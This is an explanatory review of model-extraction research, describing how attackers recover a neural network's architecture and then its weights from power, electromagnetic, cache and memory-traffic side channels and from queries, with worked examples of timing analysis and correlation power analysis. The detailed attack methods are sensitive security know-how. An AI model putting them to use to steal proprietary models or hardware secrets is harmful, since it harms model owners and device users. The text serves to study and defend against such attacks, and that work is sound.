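# Reconstructing a complete neural network by recovering its architecture and then its weights

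## What has to be recovered to copy a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Its designers lay out a structure of simple calculations, and training on examples sets the numbers inside that structure. Many companies keep their trained networks secret. They sell a network's answers over the internet, or ship the network inside cameras, cars and medical devices that give no direct access to the numbers. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild such a network from the outside. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the earliest work on the problem to 1991.

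People try to copy neural networks for two main reasons, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the product without paying for its development. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate that training models on the scale of GPT-3 and GPT-4 costs over 100 million US dollars. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to practise on, mainly to make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong classification. These are much easier to compute with access to the network's internals, which a copy provides. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95.8% and 96.7% of the adversarial examples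 made on its copies also worked on the originals.

### A network with twelve parameters

Take a network whose input is a strip of five pixels with brightness 3, 2, 2, 4, 2. Its first layer is a convolution. A short list of weights called a kernel, here (1, −1), slides along the strip one pixel at a time. At each stop the network multiplies the two pixels under the kernel by the two weights and adds the products, which gives 3 − 2 = 1, then 0, then −2, then 2. It also adds a constant called a bias, which is 0 here. Next comes the activation function ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

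$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

That leaves (1, 0, 0, 2). A pooling step then keeps only the larger value of each neighbouring pair, giving (1, 2).

These two values enter a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every value. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and applies the activation function. Neuron A has weights (2, −1) and bias 1, so it computes 2·1 − 1·2 + 1 = 1. Neuron B has weights (1, 1) and bias −2, so it also computes 1. The output layer multiplies A's value by 3 and B's by −1, adds a bias of 0, and returns 2. A classifier has one such raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit.

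The architecture of this network is the list of its layers with their types, sizes, order and fixed settings: a convolution with a kernel of size 2 and a step (stride) of 1, ReLU, pooling over windows of 2, two fully connected neurons with ReLU, and one output. The parameters are the twelve weights and biases, with three in the convolution, six in the fully connected layer and three at the output. Real image networks have more settings, such as padding (extra zeros around the edge of the image) and the number of kernels in each convolution. Some also have shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next layer or layers. Real networks also have far more parameters. According to *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), the image classifier VGG-11 has 1,056 million bits of weights at 8 bits each, which makes 132 million weights.

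### Why the architecture comes first

An attacker who mistook the convolution above for a fully connected layer would go looking for the wrong numbers. A fully connected layer from five pixels to four values has 20 weights and 4 biases, where the convolution has two weights and one bias. Both are matrix multiplications, but the convolution's matrix has a strict pattern:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0&0\\0&1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1&0\\0&0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

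Twelve of the twenty entries are fixed at zero, and the other eight repeat the same two weights. The architecture determines which entries are free, which are copies, and which input each one multiplies.

Most methods of weight recovery require the attacker to know the architecture first. Some attackers use a side channel, an unintended signal of the computation such as its power use. In correlation power analysis, they guess a weight, predict the running sum the device would then hold, and check the prediction against the measured power. They can't predict that sum without knowing which input is multiplied by which weight. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the published physical attacks and found that every one aimed at parameters either assumed the architecture was known or extracted it beforehand. Attackers who work from the network's outputs also need the architecture.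 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compute weights from critical points, which are inputs that put one neuron exactly at the threshold between inactive and active. They recover one layer, remove its effect and start on the next, and they list knowledge of the architecture among their requirements.

An attacker who trains a substitute on the network's answers can use any architecture that learns the task, though knowing the right one raises the agreement between copy and original, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024). Testing candidate architectures one by one is impractical for a large network. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) counted more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible architectures in their search space for VGG networks, and each trial means training a network for hours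 or days.

For a fully connected network, the unknown architecture is just a list of layer widths, and Liu and colleagues consider recovering it a solved problem. Convolutional networks (CNNs) have many more architectural settings. Before Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper, every attack that computed a CNN's weights from its outputs assumed the attacker already knew those settings.

### How close the copy has to be

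Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true label. Next is fidelity, the share on which it gives the same label as the original, mistakes included. If the original is right on 90% of inputs, a copy that labels every input correctly has a fidelity of only 90%. The hardest goal is functional equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like real data.

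Training alone does not achieve the hardest goal. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original network's training data and settings, but not its weights, and tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of the test images. Also fixing the random starting values and the order of the data raised this only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce tiny variations. When neither was fixed, agreement on random noise was only about 60%.

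Functional equivalence is also hard to verify. The same paper includes a proof that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights on the table, so no efficient general test is likely to exist. Rounding gets in the way too, since a computed weight is seldom right to the last digit. Carlini and colleagues therefore work with a relaxed definition. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

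$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|<\varepsilon\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here ε bounds the error in the output, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε. An extraction of one network with about 100,000 parameters reached an ε of 2<sup>−26.4</sup>, roughly 0.00000001, with a δ of one in a billion.

In simulated power attacks, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, needed orders of magnitude fewer recordings to make a usable approximate copy of a network than to recover its exact weights.

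### Exact only up to rescaling and reordering

Even a perfect attack that works from the network's answers cannot recover the original parameters, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, neuron A above has weights (2, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. A neuron with weights (4, −2), bias 2 and outgoing weight 1.5 could replace it without changing the network's output. On the pooled values (1, 2), neuron A computes 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the output. The replacement computes 4 − 4 + 2 = 2 and contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The contributions are equal for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Here c is 2, and halving the outgoing weight cancels it.

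A negative factor does not work, because weights (−2, 1) with bias −1 give a neuron that is active exactly where A is inactive. An attacker therefore needs to find the sign of each neuron's factor but not its size, and finding the signs is a hard problem of its own.

Listing a layer's neurons in a different order also doesn't change what the network computes, provided their outgoing weights move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out that a layer of d hidden neurons has d free scaling factors and d! orderings. For 128 neurons, the number of orderings has 216 digits. These differences don't make the copy worse, but comparing extracted weights with the originals one by one is pointless until someone has matched up the neurons and their scales.

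Mathematicians have partly answered whether any further ambiguity remains. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied fully connected ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. They proved that each such architecture has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines completely, up to rescaling and reordering. In that region, the number of independent quantities is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, which is 9 − 2 = 7 for the fully connected part of the small network. But they also constructed networks with no superfluous neurons whose parameters can still vary in other ways without changing the output. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody has a general description of all equivalent settings for networks with more than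 one hidden layer.

The symmetries depend on the activation function and the type of layer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), lists sign flips in place of rescaling for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind language models, have far more freedom, because one can multiply one block of weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in another block.

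All of this limits what can be learned from the network's answers. But the device that runs the network stores one particular version, with one scaling and one order, and its power use depends on the stored numbers. Physical measurements could therefore in principle determine which version it stores.

### Where the attacker stands

Some attackers have physical access to the device. They can record its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs the network, and the recording of one run is called a trace. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Smart cameras and drones are vulnerable to the same attack, because the network's owner sells them to people it has no reason to trust.

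Other attackers only run a program on the same machine as the network, typically a rented cloud server. Yan and colleagues assume that this program shares a processor chip with the network. The program can then time its own memory accesses to infer which parts of the shared cache, a small fast memory, the network has just used. Rakin and colleagues need only a program without special privileges. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies such cache and memory attacks as software side channels, separate from hardware side channels, which rely on physical measurement.

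The weakest attacker is a customer who can only send queries, each one an input with the answer it brings back. Carlini and colleagues assume this attacker and deliberately exclude timing and every other side channel. Jagielski and colleagues rank the forms the answer can take, from the winning class alone (a hard label), through scores for some or all of the classes, to the full logits. They also describe networks with a width of only 3k that take on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries to extract, however clever the attack, where p is the number of values an input can take. With 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is 256<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, queries. They add that the bound no longer holds once the attacker can see anything besides inputs and outputs.

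The positions combine. Coqueret and colleagues hold the device and choose the queries, but get only hard labels back.

### What "no prior knowledge" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "black box" loosely. Yan and colleagues complain that a well-known "black-box" attack starts from a known architecture. Coqueret and colleagues call their measurements black-box because they never practise on a device they control, but they too assume the exact architecture. It is more useful to consider each assumption separately. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to starting with no knowledge of the network. It used physical measurements of small fully connected networks to recover their layers, neurons, activation functions and weights. In a later account, *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues stress that the attack needs no training data, only random inputs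 that the attacker knows.

| What the attacker may know or have | Who relies on it | Who manages with less |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Carlini and colleagues, Rakin and colleagues, Coqueret and colleagues | Batina and colleagues recover it from measurements |
| Activation function | Carlini and colleagues: ReLU throughout | Batina and colleagues identify it |
| Number format | Carlini and colleagues: 64-bit floating point | Coqueret and colleagues also succeed with 32 bits |
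| Software framework and libraries | Yan and colleagues analyse the code beforehand | Carlini and colleagues use only the answers |
| Identical device for profiling | Horváth and colleagues list it as a standard capability | Coqueret and colleagues do without |
| Training data | Rakin and colleagues: up to 10% of the labelled set | Batina and colleagues use known random inputs |

In profiling, an attacker first uses a similar device they control to learn how known values look in the traces. The number format matters because an attacker who predicts what a chip holds has to predict the rounded value. In 16-bit floating point, for example, the closest value to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375. Qaiss and colleagues note that existing query attacks mostly rely on 64-bit arithmetic and do not carry over to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks the team studied.

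Horváth and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that an attacker who wants the parameters knows the exact values of the inputs. This is standard in physical attacks, but it can't be taken for granted when a camera or microphone feeds the network. The second, made in several attacks on FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer configures), is that the attacker also knows the hardware design, including how the chip schedules its multiplications.

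## How do side channels reveal a network's architecture?

Most processors run a network one layer at a time, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. Each type of layer repeats different operations. A convolution does the same short block of arithmetic at every position of its kernel. A fully connected layer multiplies and adds in one long run, while pooling only compares or averages a few numbers and draws little power. The chip's load changes between layers, so a trace of its power use or electromagnetic emission divides into segments. An attacker can count the segments to find the number of layers, identify each layer's type from the pattern in its segment, and estimate its size from the segment's duration.

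A single trace is often enough, because these features are large compared with the effect of any one weight. Reading operations directly off one or a few traces is called simple power analysis. Horváth and colleagues found that most published physical attacks on architecture start with it.

### From a duration to a number of neurons

Suppose a microcontroller does one multiplication at a time. Each multiplication, with the addition that follows, takes t<sub>m</sub> = 1 microsecond, and each neuron needs another t<sub>0</sub> = 4 microseconds for its bias and activation function. (The figures are invented.) A fully connected layer with n<sub>in</sub> inputs and n<sub>out</sub> neurons then lasts

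$$T=n_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{in}}\,t_m+t_0)$$

The attacker knows that the network takes 16 input values, so each neuron in the first layer takes 16 + 4 = 20 microseconds. The layer seems to last 480 microseconds, but its exact start is unclear because the device is still loading the input, so the true duration could be 25 microseconds shorter or longer. Dividing 455 and 505 by 20 gives 22.75 and 25.25, so the layer has 23, 24 or 25 neurons.

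The next layer's timing shows which candidate is right. Each neuron in that layer receives one value from every neuron in the first layer, so it takes 27, 28 or 29 microseconds, depending on the first layer's size. The layer starts and ends clearly and lasts between 279 and 283 microseconds, which must be a whole multiple of the time per neuron. Ten neurons at 28 microseconds take 280, and no multiple of 27 or 29 lies in the range, so the first layer has 24 neurons and the second has 10.

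With noisier timing, several combinations can remain possible, and the attacker has to consider all of them when analyzing the next layer. Horváth and colleagues report that, on graphics processors in particular, noise and badly aligned traces make a difference of one neuron hard to see.

Activation functions also differ in how long they take to compute. This makes it easy to tell apart ReLU and softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Sigmoid and tanh, both S-shaped functions, take about the same time, but researchers have told them apart by their power use.

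### Why convolutions are harder

Different settings of a convolution can give the same output size. For an input of width X, a kernel of width R, padding of P pixels on each side and a stride of S, the width of the output is

$$X'=\frac{X-R+2P}{S}+1$$

For the five-pixel strip and the kernel of width 2 in the twelve-parameter network, this gives 4. A kernel of width 4 with one pixel of padding on each side also gives 4, but it takes more work, with 16 multiplications instead of 8.

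On a square image, a kernel 3 pixels high and 4 wide requires exactly as many positions and multiplications as one 4 high and 3 wide. Horváth and colleagues ran both on a commercial accelerator and could still tell their electromagnetic traces apart. They also compared a 1×4 kernel with a 2×2 kernel on a 224×224-pixel image. The first needs 198,016 multiplications by their formula and the second needs 198,916, and the traces looked nearly identical apart from a slight difference in duration. All the architecture attacks they reviewed assumed square kernels, so an attacker using one of those methods could easily have mistaken the 1×4 kernel for a 2×2.

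Memory traffic gives the attacker more equations to work with, because weights, inputs and outputs can be counted separately. Weerasena and Mishra (2024), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, used these counts on chips whose processing units pass data directly to one another. In a fully connected layer, the number of weights the chip reads equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Convolutions reuse their weights and break this rule, which identifies them. On one common type of chip, which reads each weight only once, a convolution with K square kernels of width R and C input channels (three for a colour image) reads

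$$W=R^2\,C\,K$$

weights. Take a layer like the first one in VGG-16, which reads 1,728 weights and has three input channels. Then R²K is 576, which leaves eight possibilities, from one kernel of width 24 to 576 kernels of width 1. The time the chip needs for one row of output shows that the output is 224 wide. If the chip writes 3,211,264 output values in all, dividing by 224 × 224 gives K = 64, and only R = 3 fits. The reads in the second clock cycle give the stride, here 1, and the formula for the output width then gives a padding of 1. The layer's output size serves as the input size for the next layer, where the same procedure starts again.

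Weerasena and Mishra narrowed each of four well-known image networks, including AlexNet, to a single possible structure. Hua and colleagues' earlier attack on memory traffic had left 24 possibilities for AlexNet. Weerasena and Mishra's attack requires demanding access, since the attacker has to know how the accelerator is laid out and count transfers inside the chip, for instance through a malicious circuit planted during manufacture.

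### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Microcontrollers are the easiest target because they do their operations in sequence. Joud, Moellic and colleagues (2023), in *Like an Open Book?*, recorded the electromagnetic emission of a Cortex-M7, a high-end 32-bit microcontroller, as it ran fully connected and convolutional networks. Because they knew the chip maker's widely used neural network library and the usual habits of network designers, they could extract architectures from a trace with simple pattern recognition, apart from a few difficult cases. They judged this attack much less complex than recovering parameters. Some protections for the weights don't affect it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) describes a defence that performs a neuron's multiplications in random order, but the number of neurons in each layer stayed readable in the power trace.

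Accelerators, the chips built for neural networks, do many multiplications at once, so an attacker can no longer count them directly from the duration, but the strength of the signal helps. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2023), in *AI Attacks AI*, studied a small version of NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, that applies up to eight kernels in parallel. It runs a convolution with 20 kernels in batches of 8, 8 and 4. An attacker who sees three batches in the power trace knows that there are between 17 and 24 kernels. Each active kernel adds to the power use, so the height of the signal in the last batch gives the exact number. Other settings also change the trace: a larger kernel widens the individual peaks, padding adds peaks, and a larger stride shortens the whole convolution. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on traces from variants of a four-layer network, then recovered settings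 of LeNet, a small network for reading digits, with more than 95% accuracy.

A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once, but the usual software makes it finish one step, such as a convolution or an activation function, before it starts the next. Its power use drops sharply in the pause between steps. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) picked up these changes with a $3 magnetic sensor near the GPU's power cable. They recorded 500 networks and trained a classifier to label each moment of the signal with the step that was running. On 64 test networks, it labelled 96.8% of the signal correctly. It almost never missed a convolution, but it recognised only a little over half of the signal from the sigmoid and tanh activation functions. It got the whole sequence of steps right for 40 of the 64 networks.

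Maia and colleagues then estimated each layer's settings separately, and the estimates did not always fit together. To fix this they looked for the whole numbers x<sub>i</sub> closest to the first estimates x<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\min_{x_i}\ \sum_i (x_i-x_i^*)^2$$

They required every layer's output size to match the next layer's input size and every convolution to obey the formula for its output width. For example, if the first estimates were 62 for one layer's output and 66 for the next layer's input, the compromise with the smallest total error would be 64. Accuracy on the convolution settings averaged 96–97%.

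As a final test, they trained the reconstructed architectures on the same data as the originals. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the copy of the 101-layer network ResNet-101 scored 91.9% and the original 91.6%. The reconstructed AlexNet scored 85.3% and the original 81.7%. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of a correct reconstruction than it looks, because networks with different architectures can also reach it.

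### Attacks that only need a program

Many processors let the software running on them read their power use. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes DeepTheft, an attack in which Gao and colleagues used one such counter, the Running Average Power Limit interface. DeepTheft recovered complex architectures, including the settings of individual layers, even at a low sampling rate. A similar attack, Gamma-Knife, reached an accuracy of about 90% on the image networks VGGNet, ResNet, GoogleNet and MobileNet. Neither attack requires a probe or physical access, so anyone whose program is allowed to read the counter can carry them out.

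Yan and colleagues' Cache Telepathy attack used the shared cache. The software library that carries out a network's matrix multiplications splits large matrices into blocks. By watching which parts of the library's code passed through the cache, and how often, Yan and colleagues could work out the sizes of the matrices. This reduced the number of possible VGG architectures from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16, few enough to train and compare one by one.

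DeepSniffer, which Hu and colleagues published in 2020, recovered a network's sequence of layers from the traffic between a GPU and its memory. It did not measure the layers' exact sizes. Maia and colleagues point out that it chose these sizes at random from fixed sets of values.

### Recognising a known design or rebuilding an unknown one

An attack's reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which architectures the attacker was choosing between. Of the twelve attacks in Horváth and colleagues' survey that target only the architecture, five compare the trace with those of well-known networks and rank the candidates. This is reasonable because many devices run popular designs such as MobileNet, AlexNet or ResNet, an observation that *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes as the starting point for Xiang and colleagues' work.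 If the owner also used publicly available weights, the attacker may only need to recognise the design and download them.

But an attacker who works from a list of known architectures can't identify a new one, because the classifier still returns the most similar architecture on the list. According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), this limit applies to a 2024 attack by Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues on the Jetson Nano, a small computer with an Nvidia GPU. The attacker has to assume that the network is a known one.

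To rebuild an unknown design, the attacker has to identify its layers individually. An attack based on a classifier trained in advance can work on networks outside its training set. Maia and colleagues tested theirs mostly on such networks, which were randomly generated, so Kurian and colleagues go too far in arguing that these attacks always fail on configurations missing from the training data. But the test networks consisted of kinds of steps that the classifier had already learned, and the generator that built them had also built much of the training set.

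Kurian and colleagues' main point is the number of patterns an attacker would have to learn. They list 5,528 possible configurations for one layer: 432 for an ordinary convolution, 48 for a depthwise convolution (which filters each channel separately), 48 for pooling and 5,000 for a fully connected layer. A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. The same pooling layer produces quite a different signal after 32 kernels than after 8. To prepare for every pair of layers, an attacker would have to learn about 30 million patterns, and each further layer multiplies that number by 5,528.

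Their answer was to make the comparison patterns during the attack. The target was Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices whose internal design Google has not published. They recorded its electromagnetic emission while it ran the unknown network. Then they built a test network for every possible first layer, ran each on the same chip and recorded it too. To compare the recordings they used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two signals have exactly the same shape. If m<sub>x</sub> is the recording of option x, with a length of L samples, and v is the recording of the unknown network, they computed

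$$P(x,y)=\operatorname{corr}\big(m_x,\ (v_y,\,v_{y+1},\dots,v_{y+L-1})\big)$$

for every option x and every starting point y. The highest value gives the layer's settings and also the place in the trace where the layer begins.

For the image classifier MobileNet V1, the best match was a convolution with 8 kernels of size 3×3, a stride of 2, padding, and ReLU6, a version of ReLU capped at 6. Kurian and colleagues fixed this as the first layer of every later test network and varied the second layer, correctly identifying it as a depthwise convolution. They repeated this until they had accounted for the whole trace. Because they identify each layer before testing the next, the work grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of multiplying with each one. At about 3 hours a layer, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 take three and a half days. EfficientDet-Lite0, the largest network in the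 test, has 242 layers and would take a month.

The attack recovered the architectures of 18 networks for tasks such as image classification and object detection with an average accuracy of 99.91%, and it made no errors on 14 of them. Its only mistake among MobileNet V2's 308 settings was a count of 963 neurons instead of 965 in a fully connected layer. That error is small for an architecture attack, but someone who went on to recover the weights would be missing two neurons.

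This is the strongest case of reconstruction without a list of known networks, though the attacker still starts with a list of possible layers. The published list has kernel widths from 2 to 7, numbers of kernels in powers of two, and at most 1,000 neurons in a fully connected layer. It leaves out 1×1 kernels, which MobileNets use heavily, so a real attack needs a longer list. Each added option requires more test networks and time, but no retraining. The same would be true of adding a language model's attention layers, which are also not on the list. All 18 test networks were for images.

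### Where the shortcuts lead

A network's architecture includes any shortcuts that carry input to a layer from further back, as well as the ordered list of layers. Each shortcut ends in a layer that either adds two sets of values or places them side by side (concatenation). Kurian and colleagues could see both kinds of layer in the trace. One input always came from the layer just before, but they could not identify the source of the other, because the trace looked the same whichever earlier layer supplied it.

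Kurian and colleagues got around this for additions by setting the weights of the preceding layer to zero, then doing the same with each possible source in turn. The signal from the addition became weaker when both real inputs were zero. This method requires changing the weights of the network under attack. An outsider might do that by deliberately causing faults in the chip, but they did not attempt it. The method failed for concatenations because moving values next to each other produces much the same signal whatever the values are.

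In the accuracy tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly. Seventeen of the 18 networks had connections of this kind, and 13 contained concatenations. The 99.91% therefore measures how well the attack finds layers and their settings, not the connections between them. A wrong guess did not affect the recovery of later layers, so an attacker could leave the connections until the end. But anyone computing weights from predicted sums would have to work out the connections first.

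### Practice on a similar device

Nearly all of these attacks require preparation, usually profiling. Maia and colleagues tested how closely the profiled device must match the victim's. They trained their classifier on one GTX-1080 graphics card and attacked another in a different computer, and it labelled 94.5% of the signal correctly. An attacker can therefore profile a different card of the same model. When the researchers left the victim's card model out of the training data, the classifier worked well between variants of the GTX-1080, but poorly on the older GTX-960, which had no close relative in the data. They kept the software versions the same throughout because an update can also change the signal.

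Kurian and colleagues' attack requires no training in advance, but the attacker has to run thousands of test networks on the target device or in an identical setup. This is possible on a development board but may not be on a locked commercial product. The table lists what the main attacks require and what they fail to determine. It draws partly on Kurian and colleagues' own comparison.

| Attack | Preparation | What stays undetermined |
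|---|---|---|
| Joud and colleagues | Study of the chip's software library | Stride, padding, type of pooling, activation function after convolutions |
| Yan and colleagues | Study of the matrix library's code | Stride, type of pooling, ReLU6 and softmax |
| Maia and colleagues | Training on the same GPU model and software | ReLU6 and softmax, settings of layers other than convolutions |
| Gupta and colleagues | Training on the same accelerator | Activation function (the tested version supports only ReLU) |
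| Weerasena and Mishra | Knowledge of the accelerator's layout | Pooling settings, unless they are typical ones |
| Kurian and colleagues | Test networks on the target device | Source of the shortcuts into concatenations |

Some chips run all of a network's layers at the same time, each on a different input. FINN, a framework for FPGAs, does this by giving each layer its own circuit, so the chip's trace mixes all the layers together. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recorded such a trace with a sensor circuit on the same FPGA, which an attacker could install remotely where several customers share a chip. After training on all eight possible versions of the hardware, they could identify how many calculations ran in parallel and whether the numbers had 4 or 6 bits with more than 95% accuracy, and without error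 when they averaged four traces. They assumed the network itself, a five-layer digit classifier, was known, so their attack recovers facts about the hardware. An attacker needs these facts before trying to measure the weights on such a chip.

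## Can power and electromagnetic measurements reveal every weight?

Once attackers know the architecture, they can start recovering the weights. Changing one weight alters only a few bits in a register, the small store that holds the number a processor is working on, so it has very little effect on a single trace. Attackers therefore record traces while the network processes thousands or millions of different inputs, then look for a statistical pattern. The standard method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers published in 2004 as a way to recover secret keys from chips. It works on both power use and electromagnetic emissions.

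### Guessing a weight from the bits it produces

A chip usually computes a neuron's weighted sum one product at a time. It starts from zero and adds each product to a running sum z:

$$z_{i+1}=w_i\,x_i+z_i,\qquad z_0=0$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an input known to the attacker, and w<sub>i</sub> is a secret weight. The chip stores each sum in binary, and the ones and zeros influence how much power the chip draws. Attackers use two simple models of this influence, called leakage models. In the Hamming-weight model, power rises with the number of ones in the new sum. In the Hamming-distance model, it rises with the number of bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one. If 7 (111 in binary) overwrites 5 (101), the Hamming weight is 3 and the Hamming distance is 1.

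Suppose the first weight of a neuron is 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 3 and 5. Multiplying each candidate weight by these inputs gives three products, and each product has a Hamming weight.

| Candidate weight | Products | In binary | Hamming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 11, 101 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 | 10, 110, 1010 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 11, 1001, 1111 | 2, 2, 4 |

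The attacker compares each row of predictions h with the measured power p, using the correlation coefficient:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)(p_j-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^2\ \sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}}$$

If the three measurements are 7, 7 and 9 units, candidate 3 has a correlation of 1 and the other two have 0.5, so the weight is 3. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses or how much the rest of the chip draws, because the correlation doesn't depend on either.

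If the measurements are 6, 7 and 7, candidates 1 and 2 both reach a correlation of 1, so the attacker cannot tell them apart. More positive inputs would not help, because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left without changing how many are 1s. Later weights are easier to separate because their products are added to a running sum. For example, if the running sum is 1 and the next input is 1, a weight of 1 gives 2 (10 in binary), while a weight of 2 gives 3 (11 in binary), which contains one more 1.

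The first weight can also be hard to recover for practical reasons. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, could not recover it on an FPGA because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which masked the signal. They instead guessed the first two weights together. Each weight had 8 bits, so they had to test 65,536 pairs, and about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the right one.

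### Weight by weight and layer by layer

Guessing many weights together quickly becomes impossible, since a kernel with nine 8-bit weights has 256<sup>9</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, possible settings. An attacker who recovers the weights one at a time tests only 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates. The attacker must work in order, because predicting the second sum requires the first weight. The same recordings can be used for all the weights, since each weight affects the signal at a different moment.

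The attacker also has to recover the layers in order, because the second layer's inputs can only be calculated once the first layer's weights are known. An error in one weight therefore causes errors in the predictions for everything that depends on it. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) called this the snowball effect.

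They attacked a microcontroller that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Such a number consists of a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction f, and has the value

$$(-1)^s\cdot 2^e\cdot 1.f$$

To avoid trying all 4.3 billion combinations of 32 bits, they first tested the exponent with the leading eight bits of the fraction, then searched more finely around the best candidates. On a network with five hidden layers, they recovered all 64 weights with an error below 0.00001. But they had built this network for the test, and it was untrained, with only positive weights and no biases.

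Biases are harder to recover than weights because no input multiplies them, so each bias adds the same amount in every run. When the sum is much larger than the bias, rounding can also remove most of the bias's effect. In simulations of single neurons, Joud and colleagues recovered 96.8% of weights to within 0.001, but only 35.8% of biases, counting only those whose sign they had found correctly.

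### One exact weight on a microcontroller

Profiling lets an attacker measure how much power each Hamming weight draws instead of relying on a general model. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used it to recover one 32-bit weight exactly. They recorded 50,000 traces of 500 random networks whose weights they knew. For each Hamming weight of the product, they calculated the average signal at five moments and how far single recordings strayed from it. They then recorded the target network and gave each candidate weight ŵ a score:

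$$L(\hat w)=\sum_i \log p\big(t_i \mid c_i(\hat w)\big)$$

Here t<sub>i</sub> is the signal at the five moments in trace i, and c<sub>i</sub>(ŵ) is the Hamming weight that the candidate ŵ predicts for that trace. The score adds up how well the predictions fit the recordings, and the attack selects the candidate with the highest score.

The attack searched for the weight between −2 and 2, a range that contains about 2.1 billion floating-point numbers. It began with 40,001 evenly spaced values, refined the best six, and finished with 22,550 exact candidates. The best six included the true weight, 1.43. The other five were a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, and −1.43. These all have the same fraction bits as 1.43 and differ only in the exponent or the sign. The attack found the exact weight in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

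This result is very precise, but the target was easy. The weight was the first one in the first layer, so the attacker chose its input and had no earlier weights to recover. The attacker also knew the architecture, and Fillo and colleagues practiced on the same board they attacked. They left deeper layers to future work.

### When many weights leak at once

Faster chips multiply several weights at once, and a measurement of the whole chip's power combines their signals. Brosch and colleagues studied a common design in which parallel units multiply the same input by different weights. Wrong candidate weights ranked above the correct one once about 15 units worked in parallel in a noise-free simulation, and once eight did on a real FPGA. They concluded that attacking a larger chip of this design requires measuring electromagnetic emissions close to a few units instead of the whole chip's power.

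In *BarraCUDA* (2023, final version 2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two of Nvidia's small Jetson computers without isolating a few units in this way. They made up for the noise by using a very large number of traces. Researchers had previously recovered only architectures from the physical emissions of GPUs. The target was a version of the image network EfficientNet-B0. On the older computer, which used 16-bit floating-point numbers, they reported recovering all 9,564 parameters of the first two layers, including biases, with up to 20 million traces. For each weight, they searched the 35,330 such numbers between −5 and 5.

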